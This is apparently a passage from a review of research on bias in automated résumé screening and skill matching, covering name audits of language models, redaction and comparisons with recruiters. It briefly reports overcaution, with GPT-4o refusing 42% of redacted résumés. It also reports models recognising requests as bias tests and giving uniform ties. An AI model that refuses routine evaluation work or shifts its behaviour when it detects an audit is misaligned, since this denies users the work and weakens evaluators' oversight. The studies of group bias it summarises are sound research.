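Men and women with similar backgrounds also write their résumés differently. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, started with 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms. They paired 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had the same degree and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of each other. They then trained models to predict an applicant's gender from the résumé text.

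Researchers removed names, gendered words such as "waitress", and hobbies from résumés, then tested how well models could tell women's résumés from men's. A model that only weighed words had an AUROC of 0.75, and a larger language model had 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen woman's résumé as more likely to be a woman's than a randomly chosen man's, so guessing scores 0.5. Among adverbs, "technically" and "aggressively" pointed to men, while "diligently" and "collaboratively" pointed to women.

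The study doesn't show that software finds fewer skills in women's résumés, and its design would make such a gap hard to detect. The team measured skills with a dictionary before pairing people, so if the dictionary missed more of the women's skills, the pairs would have contained the same error and not revealed it.

Wording can also affect models that judge résumés directly. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptors coded as male raised salary estimates in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role tested, when work history, education and skills were identical.

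The evidence on nationality comes from a very small sample. Li, Li and Lu (2023), in *National Origin Discrimination in Deep-learning-powered Automated Resume Screening*, used 105 résumés collected in Singapore, 48 from Chinese, 28 from Indian and 29 from Malaysian candidates. Their software turned each résumé and each of nine job ads into a vector, then selected the ten closest résumés for each ad. The least-selected group was selected at 0.31 times the rate of the most-selected group. This result is based on only 90 selections, and the study doesn't report whether the three groups were equally suited to the jobs. The study measures group fairness in matching and has no extraction step.

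The proposed fix weighted each word by its frequency in the group that used it least, divided by its frequency in the group that used it most. "Management" got 0.97 and "shanghai" 0.14. The ratio between the groups' selection rates rose to 0.78, and the share of selected candidates who suited the job stayed at 62%. But "audit" got only 0.57, so the software discounted a real accounting skill because one group mentioned it more often. Deshpande, Pan and Foulds (2020), in *Mitigating Demographic Bias in AI-based Resume Filtering*, had earlier tried a similar correction for keyword matching, reasoning that writing style correlates with ethnicity.

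Vásquez-Rodríguez and colleagues found gaps between languages by comparing documents, not people, so their results don't show how the software would treat a Portuguese speaker applying in French.

Some of these differences may shrink as more applicants have a language model write their résumés. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) found no broad gender difference in length, or in assertive and cooperative wording, among German résumés written by language models. Using a model would help less with omissions than with style, because a model asked to polish Marta's résumé can't add a skill she never mentioned.

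### Matching that keeps people in gender-typical jobs

Skills-based matching could let people move into occupations where they have the skills but no experience. *Gender mobility in the labor market with skills-based matching models* (Adhikari, Vethman and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such matching would also lead people to move between jobs done mostly by women and jobs done mostly by men. The researchers had no real matching data, so they simulated it.

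1. They took the work activities that O\*NET lists for each occupation and drew five at random.
2. Nine matching models, combining three ways of turning text into vectors with three ways of comparing them, found the ten occupations with the most similar activities.
3. The team correlated the share of women in each occupation with the average share of women in its ten matches.

Across the nine models, the correlation between an occupation's gender mix and that of its matches was between 0.57 and 0.72, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two rise together in a straight line. Someone leaving an occupation dominated by one gender would therefore tend to get suggestions for occupations with a similar gender mix.

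This pattern may not be an error. Dental assistants and nurses share real skills, and the study has no benchmark for the correlation that a perfect matcher would produce. Stereotypes learned by language models are unlikely to be the main cause, because the highest correlation, 0.72, came from a method that only counts words and isn't trained on other text. The pattern probably comes largely from the activities themselves and from how O\*NET describes them.

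When the team replaced the word-counting method's standard similarity measure with one trained on examples of good and bad matches, the correlation fell to 0.60, but the chance that the model scored a good match above a bad one also fell, from 94% to 90%. Forster and colleagues cite this study as evidence that historical assignment patterns can restrict movement between gender-typical occupations, but the study used no records of past matches and did not follow real workers.

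Models can also associate skills with a gender. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tested assistants that process both images and text. The assistants attributed five of 21 skills to women and two, "lead" and "work under pressure", to men. An extractor that infers implicit skills might make the same associations from a gendered word in a résumé, though this study didn't test résumés.

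### The Graz proposal

In July 2026, Forster and colleagues at the Know Center research institute in Graz proposed a way to look for such problems before matching begins. They have not tested it as a complete system. The part they describe in detail covers chatbots that interview candidates, and they leave CVs for later work.

The first stage checks the skill profiles in two ways, one of which is an audit of past data. For each skill or cluster of related skills, the auditor records the share of assignments that went to each group and flags any whose shares differ greatly from those in the overall population. In the paper's hypothetical example, "cleaning" goes to female-coded profiles 87% of the time and "electrical engineering" to male-coded profiles 91% of the time.

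In the other check, the auditor edits the text, runs the extractor again, and compares the two skill lists. The edit either swaps gendered pronouns and job terms for their counterparts or inserts stereotyped phrases into a neutral transcript. If "cleaning" disappears when the wording becomes less feminine, the extractor was relying on gendered wording rather than the work described.

The system blocks a profile until someone corrects it if a required field is missing, a contradiction is unresolved, or the profile misrepresents someone in a way tied to a protected characteristic. It logs less serious problems and passes them to the second stage, where separate software agents for the candidate, the company and the regulator each rank the matches. A voting rule then combines the rankings. The regulator's agent uses the logged problems to set its fairness thresholds.

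The audit of shares can't distinguish an extraction error from a real difference. If 87% of the people in the data who had worked as cleaners were women, the 87% figure would be correct. The swap test is better because it keeps the described work the same, but it would miss Marta's problem because her sentence has no gendered word to swap. The proposal includes a suitable test in its list of evidence for assessors, which covers annotated CVs, correct reference profiles and comparisons of extraction quality across groups, languages and communication styles. An employer could run those comparisons without building the rest of the system.

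### Does a fixed taxonomy treat everyone alike?

Defenders of a fixed taxonomy can argue that it is the fairest option available because it applies the same list and the same rules to every résumé. A phrase lookup gives the same output whatever name is at the top, and it can't penalise a group it has no means of recognising. Anyone can also inspect the list.

A fixed phrase list applies the same rules to every applicant, which is an advantage over a language model whose output may change with the name. But the hypothetical applicants above also faced identical rules, and 80% of one group passed compared with 43% of the other. Identical rules treat groups equally only if the list covers each group's phrases equally well, which depends on whose documents its makers used. CareerBuilder collected its phrases from résumés and ads, so wording common among its users was most likely to be included.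 The taxonomy could also be more detailed for some kinds of work than others. Adhikari and colleagues cite research that links low pay in female-dominated occupations partly to the low visibility of the skills involved.

A comparison between groups could show which phrases to add. Applicants could also choose their skills from the taxonomy themselves, which would avoid extraction. Marta could then tick "spreadsheet software", and her English would not cause the skill to be missed. However, the women in Murciano-Goroff's study listed fewer of the programming languages they had used, even though the name of a programming language can't be paraphrased. A form that asked about every required skill might narrow that difference, because applicants would not have to decide which skills to mention, but they would still have to judge whether they knew each one well enough to say yes.

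## Do language models that judge résumés favour some groups?

Most language models released since 2024 either show no clear preference or slightly favour women and Black candidates when résumés are otherwise identical, while a 2023 model favoured men and White candidates. The gaps are usually small and vary with the model, the task and how the résumé signals the group. Disabled candidates are at a disadvantage on average. The evidence comes mainly from paired-résumé audits, which measure group fairness, not extraction accuracy.

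### Amazon's tool and a search by name

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software that scored job applicants from one to five stars, according to Dastin's (2018) Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. The software learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company. According to Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two all-women colleges.

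Amazon noticed the problem in 2015 and made the software treat such terms as neutral. By early 2017 it had abandoned the tool because it couldn't rule out the software learning other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. The version of Dastin's story in Arab News (2018) adds that the results were almost random, so the tool probably ranked men badly too.

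Language models learn from far more text than one company's records, but names can still affect their judgments. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) treated screening as a search that selected the résumés whose vectors were closest to the job description's. The name is part of the text, so changing it changes the résumé's vector.

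The three encoders tested favoured White-associated names over Black-associated ones in 85% of cases, and female-associated names over male ones in 11.1%. Black men did worse in up to 100% of cases. Each case is a statistical test over many résumés, not a comparison between two applicants. Some cases showed no significant difference, so men were not favoured in all of the remaining 88.9%. How common a name was also affected selection, so some of the apparent racial preference could be a reaction to rare names.

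Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, found that 75% of the hiring-fairness results they reviewed had no estimate of variability. Without one, an average can hide a lot of risk. Suppose a tool's impact ratio averages 0.85 across an employer's vacancies and follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 0.05, about 16% of vacancies will have a ratio below 0.8, a common warning level. If it is 0.10, about 31% will.

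### A change of direction after 2023

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 postings for entry-level jobs at large American companies, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

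Only pairs with different answers affect the gap:

gap = (pairs with a yes only for the White name − pairs with a yes only for the Black name) ÷ all pairs

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points ((953 − 443) ÷ 24,024). Field experiments with human employers found bias in the same direction.

Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, though two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama 3.1 8B. The other four models had no clear gap. The gender results, from 48,048 pairs per model, followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender data favoured women.

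In this selection of models, positive numbers favour White or male names and negative numbers favour Black or female names:

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

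The evidence for the change of direction comes from a single 2023 model, so we can't conclude from this study that models of that generation generally favoured White men. Gao and colleagues also report that race and gender gaps rise and fall together across models. Claude 3 Haiku doesn't fit that pattern well, because it had the largest preference for women and no clear preference by race.

A small gap can also hide many decisions that depend on the name. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. The published gap implies that roughly 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name. Most of the differences cancel out in the average, but they would still affect individual applicants. Some may be reactions to a particular name and have little to do with race.

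The set-up was also far from a real screening. The model received the company, job title, location and posting date, but not the job's requirements, so it had no list of skills to compare with the candidate's record. It answered in one word, and the researchers switched off reasoning, which lets some models work through a problem before answering. Entry-level jobs may differ from senior ones, where a model has more work history to judge.

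Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models and found even less bias. They submitted applications for hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only in the name. None of the 36 comparisons between groups that they had planned in advance was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 points on a base rate of 56%. Black names got slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 on a scale of 1 to 5, but this gap was closer to zero in a small rerun with reasoning switched on.

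They also checked that their method could detect bias by adding known disparities. When they added a disparity of 0.50 places to the triage rankings, they measured 0.48. The smallest added disparities were harder to distinguish from zero, and the study used only 12 base profiles per field, so it could have missed very small preferences. Roy and colleagues' audit of open-weight models also found name effects close to zero.

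### Stating the group outright

Gaps are larger when the résumé states a candidate's group. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) built résumés for 177 American occupations and added a block stating the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each of 29 models chose between the candidates in 70,800 pairs. The candidates differed in qualifications as well as group, and a regression separated the two effects.

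The regression gives a number β for each group. For two equally qualified candidates,

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β

where p is the chance that the model picks the one from the group in question. For women β was 0.119, which makes p about 53%. For Black candidates it was 0.079, or about 52%. Wang and colleagues express the same results as women being selected 13% more often than men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. The advantage for women was worth about as much as an extra year of education.

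These averages cover the 20 models that had gone through alignment, which is further training on curated examples to teach a model to follow human preferences. All 20 favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates. The team compared ten of these models with their pre-alignment versions and found that alignment had increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%.

Those percentages are large because the initial preference for the woman was tiny. The published figures imply that the chance of picking her rose from about 50.6% to 53.2%. Before alignment, the models barely responded to qualifications, so the small effect of group on their choices isn't evidence that they judged fairly.

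Webster found the same problem in a commercial chatbot. He submitted three invented résumés under 18 names to 13 versions of eight AI platforms, asking each to score them from 1 to 100. The fast version of Grok gave almost every name the same score on two of the résumés. But when he submitted résumés for the wrong job, it scored an HR manager, a bank call-centre manager and a finance manager 92, 92 and 89 for an HR post. The fast version of ChatGPT gave them 83, 61 and 24. An audit that only compared scores across names would make Grok look fairer than ChatGPT.

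### Why audits of the same models disagree

The preference for women also appears with Japanese-format résumés. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female Japanese names. Five models scored them in Japanese on a scale of 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average, a net advantage of about one point for every six comparisons. They also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, even though men dominate management in Japan.

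But different models favoured women most in the two countries. The Japanese study measured each gap as a share of the standard deviation of the score differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured women (0.31), while Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant gap (0.07). In the American yes-or-no test, Llama 3.3 70B significantly favoured women and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gap. The studies differed in language, jobs, résumés and output format, and a score can change by a point when a yes-or-no answer would stay the same.

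The type of output can also affect which group a model favours within one study. In *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.3 70B gave résumés with Asian markers the lowest average score of any group, by only a hundredth of a point, but the best average position when it ranked five candidates together. The ranked résumés came from different people, so some of the difference may reflect their qualifications. GPT-4o-mini ranked women ahead of men in the same study, but in the salary test by Keita and colleagues it estimated $899 more for the male version of a résumé.

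Keita and colleagues tested five models in two recruiter roles, and men got the higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations, by 1% to 3%. The male and female résumés differed in their descriptions as well as in name, title and pronouns. For example, the male version might describe a "technical lead" and the female version an "understanding" people manager. When both versions had the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior role. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions explained the rest.

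| Audit | Signal of the group | Output | Gender result | Race result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes or no | Women mostly ahead after 2023 | Black candidates ahead or no clear gap after 2023 |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated in the résumé | Choice of two | Women ahead | Black candidates mostly ahead |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Name | Score, 1 to 10 | Women ahead | Not tested |
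| Webster | Name and email | Score, 1 to 100 | No single direction | No single direction |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns, memberships and wording | Salary | Men ahead | Varied by model |

The job ad can also change the result, and Gao and colleagues' test left out almost all of the ad. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested ads with different wording on six models. Assertive wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and cooperative wording partly reversed this. Coded language that hints at excluding some groups lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The effect size was 0.31 for women and 0.65 to 0.76 for non-White candidates, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every score in one group is above every score in the other. The main cause was the explicit label of the candidate's group, so the effect may be weaker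 in software where only a name indicates the group.

Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

An audit can also fail because the applications give the model no basis for ranking them. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and allowed ties, the models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties weren't specific to race. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. The researchers got usable rankings only after they varied the candidates' quality and balanced the names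 across the quality levels.

### Does removing names solve it?

Removing names reduces the gender gap when the name is the only difference between résumés. In the Japanese study, software replaced each name with a placeholder, which made the male and female résumés identical, so the advantage for women necessarily shrank, by 0.135 points from 0.139. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender reduced the gap by only 0.023 points, which was not statistically significant.

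About 17% of the pairs of identical résumés received different scores, even though the researchers had set the models to always choose their most likely answer. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, more than three times the average advantage for women. This noise doesn't favour any group, but it can still determine who is shortlisted.

Redacting names can also cause problems. GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés with the placeholder. In Webster's audit, the fast version of Gemini scored an underqualified candidate 8 to 24 points higher with "Name Redacted" than with any of the names. An employer that used such a model and redacted only some résumés would give an advantage to the applicants whose names were hidden.

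Real résumés contain clues to ethnicity and gender besides names. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote a résumé without a name for each of 100 job ads in Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each, which differed only in an added section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. These details suggested a gender and one of four ethnic groups. For example, a Malay man might list Malay and silat, a martial art, and an Indian woman might list Tamil and classical dance.

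Models could identify the intended ethnicity from these details alone with an F1 of 0.93 to 1.00, and the gender with an F1 of 0.91 to 0.98. Languages alone were almost enough to reveal ethnicity. Removing them in a test of Gemini 3 Flash lowered the F1 for ethnicity from 0.97 to 0.13. Activities, volunteering and hobbies revealed gender.

In one experiment, 18 models compared each version with the original résumé, which had no such section. The table gives the average share of wins, with a tie counting as half:

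| Type of job | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Mostly female | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Mixed | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

Every group did better than the original, probably because the models rewarded the extra information. The differences between groups, which ranged from 3.5 to 6.9 points, are the better measure of unequal treatment.

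In a second experiment, the models scored each résumé separately. Men's versions ranked above women's in all four ethnic groups, the opposite of most results for names. The men's hobbies included robotics and building computers, and the women's included baking, so a model may have taken some hobbies as evidence of skill. The 41 versions for each job should have tied for the top score, but on average, a group had a top-scoring résumé in only about 30% of jobs. Most of that shortfall affected every group, while the gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6.3 points.

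Hobbies can imply skills, so the team repeated the comparison on four models, adding only the line about languages. The Chinese version won most often in all four. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 points for a small Mistral model to 13.3 for GPT-5-mini.

Tan and colleagues consider the languages irrelevant because none of the ads required one. But about 74% of Singapore's population is Chinese, and I think an employer there might reasonably value Mandarin in a customer service manager even if the ad doesn't mention it. The test shows clearly that the details change the outcome, but not how much of the change is unjustified. The details were also deliberately stereotyped, so real résumés would probably reveal less about an applicant's group.

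Requiring models to give a short explanation before the verdict didn't reliably help. The average gap between groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points, with half of the models improving and half getting worse.

The Singapore details did not include schools, but schools also remain on a résumé after names are removed. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Iso and colleagues in which recent models showed less bias on gender and race but still showed significant bias linked to educational background. Writing style can also be a clue to a candidate's group. Keita and colleagues cite research in which text in African American English led models to suggest less prestigious jobs. Removing a school or rewriting a candidate's sentences would also remove information that an employer may need.

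### Disability, age and AI-written résumés

Candidates who reported a disability fared worst in Wang and colleagues' audit. Aligned models selected them 6% less often than equally qualified candidates who reported no disability. That figure is an average, and some models favoured disabled candidates. Alignment increased the average penalty by 152%, and it also increased the advantages for women and Black candidates.

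The researchers looked for a cause in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose data is fully public. In the safety part of that data, 4.6% of examples mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider for examples that argued for a group's equal standing, which were 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race. This fits the results, but it is a correlation in one model family, and nobody retrained a model on more balanced data to see whether the penalty disappeared.

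Few applicants state a disability on a résumé, so an award or a membership is a more realistic clue. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Glazko and colleagues in which disability-related awards lowered GPT-4's ranking of an otherwise identical résumé. Instructions to be fair reduced the effect, unlike the instruction about gender in the Japanese study.

There is much less evidence on age. The audits described here varied names and stated groups but not age, although graduation dates and long work histories reveal it even without a name. Webster cites an analysis by Sariola and colleagues of data from an experiment on age discrimination in hiring. After the researchers corrected for bias in the test labels, classifiers that looked unbiased by the usual measures had a 10% disparity. Those classifiers learned from hiring data, so the result shows how an audit can miss age bias but not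 how today's language models treat older applicants.

A model might also favour résumés written in its own style. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines this possibility, and Castleman and colleagues had two different models write their test résumés for this reason. In the Japanese study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both converted the résumés and scored them, but this can't explain the gender gap, because the male and female versions had the same text. In real hiring, though, such a preference could help applicants who use the same model as the employer, and it would put some groups at a disadvantage if they use such tools less.

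### What this means for tools that match skills

None of these audits tested a product that extracts skills and compares two lists. A phrase lookup would pass a name audit because it ignores names. It would also ignore silat, baking and, unless the ad asks for it, Mandarin. This is an advantage over a model that judges the whole résumé, but a lookup can still miss skills that an applicant words differently from its list.

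Tools that compare whole documents as vectors are closer to Wilson and Caliskan's set-up, and a vendor could reduce the risk of bias by encoding only the extracted skills. Asking a language model to rate skills separately is a weaker safeguard. In the study by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o's ratings for résumés with Asian markers rose by 0.40 for skill relevance and 0.80 for cultural fit, so narrowing the question to skills may have reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

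Evidence from products in use is scarce. Webster cites a study by Kassir and colleagues of 60 assessment models that a hiring platform built for 26 employers, with data on about 400,000 candidates. The impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates compared with White candidates and 0.98 for women compared with men. The researchers work for the platform, and its models are job-specific assessments, not skill matchers. The ratios also come from real applicants with different qualifications, so they can't be compared directly with gaps between identical résumés.

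The swap test that Forster and colleagues propose compares only the extracted skills. An auditor of a skill-matching product could also save each résumé's score and rank. If the skill lists are the same but the scores differ, some other part of the résumé is reaching the scoring model.

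## Is automated screening fairer than recruiters working alone?

Automated screening can be fairer than recruiters, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that it is. In field experiments, American employers called back White applicants more often than Black applicants with equivalent résumés, so a model that ignored race would be an improvement. But in a test on nearly 90,000 past applications to one firm, models trained in the usual way selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the firm's recruiters had.

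Some studies compare a model with a recruiter, and others compare recruiters who are given a model's output with recruiters who aren't. Still others compare one model with another, which can't show whether either is fairer than a recruiter. Most of the studies measure group fairness or matching validity, and none directly measures extraction accuracy.

### How employers treated equivalent résumés

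The best-known experiment on employers is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they sent 4,870 invented résumés to more than 1,300 newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. They normally sent each ad two stronger and two weaker résumés, and in each pair randomly gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.67. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience.

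Employers also gave Black applicants less credit for being better qualified. The stronger résumés showed more experience, fewer gaps in employment and more computer skills. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black names, an increase that could be due to chance. So a recruiter can read a skill correctly and still give it little weight, an error that a phrase lookup can't make.

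In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) report a much larger test, which began in 2019. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 firms, normally eight per job, half with Black names and half with White ones. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. The impact ratio is 0.92, far better than 0.67, partly because these firms contacted applicants much more often overall. On average, employers contacted men and women equally often, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The contact rate was 0.6 percentage points lower for applicants over 40.

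The 2001 experiment better measures people working without software, because most of its résumés arrived by fax. The 108 firms took applications through their websites, and some may well have filtered or ranked applicants automatically, so their gap of about 2 points measures the whole hiring process, including any software. Kline and colleagues found that the gap varied little between the outside vendors that ran the firms' hiring sites, so screening software probably doesn't explain why some firms discriminated more than others. But this comparison could not detect a bias that all the vendors shared.

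### Putting a model in the recruiter's place

Software, like a fixed taxonomy, applies the same rules to every résumé, which is an argument for using it over recruiters alone. Kline and colleagues offer some indirect support. They found much smaller racial gaps in callbacks at firms that called applicants from only a few phone numbers, a sign of centralised hiring. No other trait they examined predicted a small gap as strongly. They suggest that rules at these firms replace the judgement of individual managers. But this is a correlation, and centralised hiring can still rely on people rather than software.

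Language models' results in name audits also look fairly good next to these experiments. Gao and colleagues modelled their audit on the Fortune 500 study, and most of their newer models had smaller race gaps than the employers. They conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo, their only model from 2023, was more biased than the employers, whose gap they put at 1.6 points, an estimate within employers and occupations. But the employer study's main figure is 2.1 points, almost exactly the gap they found for GPT-3.5-turbo.

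These audits tested only names. To compare a model with recruiters on real applicants, researchers need records of what happened to the people each chose, and most such studies predate today's language models. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) studied a machine-learning résumé screener. Aka, Palikot and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) that it improved on human reviewers' selections and gave more interviews to nontraditional candidates. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an audit of ChatGPT, cites a 2022 field study by Pisanelli in which screening with a simple language model cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with recruiters. Both studies are dated, but they show that a screener can be fairer than recruiters.

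Whether automated screening is fairer than recruiters working alone depends heavily on its training data. Cowgill argues that an algorithm can remove the bias in past decisions only if those decisions were inconsistent enough. Suppose a firm's recruiters interview 300 applicants from well-known colleges, and 60 of them pass (20%). The recruiters almost always reject people from lesser-known colleges, but in one busy month they interview 20, and 8 of those pass (40%). A model trained to predict who passes can learn from these 20 people that the recruiters were wrong. If the recruiters had been perfectly consistent, there would be no interview results for anyone from a lesser-known college, and the model would have no evidence against their habit. A model trained to predict who gets an interview would copy the habit in either case.

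An employer doesn't have to wait for recruiters to be inconsistent. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, a working paper that a journal published in 2026, built a screener that takes chances on purpose. It ranks applicants by

score = predicted chance of being hired + a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of the prediction

Suppose a model gives an applicant who resembles hundreds of earlier ones a 10% chance of success and a bonus of 1 point. It gives another applicant, with an unusual degree and work history, an 8% chance and a bonus of 5 points. An ordinary model would pick the first applicant, but this one adds the bonus to the chance, so it picks the second (13 against 11) and then learns from how the interview goes. According to HR Dive, applicants with unusual majors, locations and work histories earned a bonus, and bonuses tended to be higher for underrepresented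 groups.

The team ran this algorithm and two ordinary ones on the applications a Fortune 500 firm had received over 40 months for professional services jobs. One of the ordinary algorithms was trained only once, and the other updated as new applicants came in. MIT Sloan reports that the firm had rejected roughly 95% of applicants at the résumé stage.

| Screener | Hiring rate of those it selected, against the firm's own screening | Black and Hispanic applicants selected |
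|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | Higher | Far fewer |
| Model with the uncertainty bonus | Higher | More than double the share |

Both kinds of model picked people who were more likely to be hired, but only the model with the bonus also made the selected group more diverse. An employer who looked only at hiring rates would miss this difference.

The study tested algorithms on old applications, so nobody got an interview because of an algorithm. It measured quality by whether the firm would have hired the person, which is a judgement made by the firm's own staff. If the interviewers were biased, a model that predicts their decisions well would look better than it is.

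A newer experiment compares software with recruiters on interviews instead of résumés. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had an AI tool and professional recruiters assess the same recorded answers, then followed the applicants' later careers. The tool was substantially better than the recruiters at predicting who would find employment, and the recruiters' ratings showed several cognitive biases that the tool's did not. But requiring an AI-assessed interview can also change who applies. Aka and colleagues studied about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs and required some of them to do one. Those applicants were about 53% less likely to continue their application, and the requirement was most likely to deter women and the most qualified applicants. If one group stops applying, the shortlist can become less equal even when the software assesses everyone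 fairly.

### The same error at many employers

A biased recruiter affects one employer's applicants, while a flaw in a widely sold product can affect the same applicant at many employers. Suppose Dana applies to ten wholesalers, and each has a 26% chance of overlooking her experience with invoices. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten overlook it is 0.26^10, or about one in 700,000. If all ten use the same extractor with the same settings, they either all find it or all miss it, so the chance is 26%. The average number of misses is 2.6 in both cases, but with the shared extractor the misses all fall on the same applicants, who can't avoid them by applying to another of the ten.

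Discrimination by people is easier to escape, at least in part. Kline and colleagues estimate that the worst fifth of the firms they studied accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. An applicant ignored by one of those firms would on average have been treated better at most of the others, although the data are compatible with all 108 firms favouring White names at least slightly.

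It is unclear how widely a vendor's errors repeat across employers in practice. Gao and colleagues, describing a lawsuit against Workday, write that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use its AI-powered screening software. That share seems high for features that employers have to configure, but even a much lower one would cover a great many applicants. Employers using the same product also choose different criteria and cut-offs, which makes their errors less alike. Sharing a product also lets the vendor fix an extraction error for all its customers at once, while 108 firms with biased managers have to be corrected one at a time.

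### Giving recruiters a model's report

Most employers use software to advise recruiters, so it is more practical to ask how a model's output changes recruiters' choices. In a study first titled *Better Together*, Aka and colleagues ran two experiments on the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the researchers work. The platform's AI interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions and rates each required skill as not familiar, junior, mid-level or senior.

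In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed this interview. Some recruiters saw the résumé and a score from 0 to 100 for how well its keywords matched the job. Others also saw the interview report. Each group drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager interviewed every shortlisted candidate without knowing which group had chosen them.

Of the candidates recruiters chose with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The difference is 17.5 points, but with only 140 finalists, the margin of error is wide, from about 1 to 34 points. In the second experiment, 34,493 applicants for one junior job were randomly assigned to do the AI interview or not. The shortlists had 35 people each, and the pass rates were 54% and 34%. Under the study's permutation test, a gap this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time, though the gap was clearer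 after adjusting for differences between the candidates.

The paper describes the comparison group as choosing from résumés alone, but those recruiters also had the keyword score, so the result is better evidence against keyword matching than against unaided recruiters. The score barely distinguished between candidates at the top of the list, who clustered just below its ceiling of 96.5. Candidates chosen by recruiters with the interview report had keyword scores 5.6 points lower on average, but were 25 percentage points more likely to be at least mid-level in every skill the interview covered.

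The study also compares the skills on the résumé with those in the interview, which matters for every skill extractor. The second job required React, JavaScript and CSS, which are used to build web pages.

| Required skills listed on the résumé but rated "not familiar" | Applicants who did the interview | Earlier micro1 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 21.3% | 21.6% |
| At least two | 12.4% | 10.4% |
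| All three | 7.5% | 5.2% |

A perfect extractor would credit all of these people with the skill, because it is on their résumés. More accurate extraction therefore can't remove this source of bad matches, and a fairer extractor could still reward applicants who overstate their skills.

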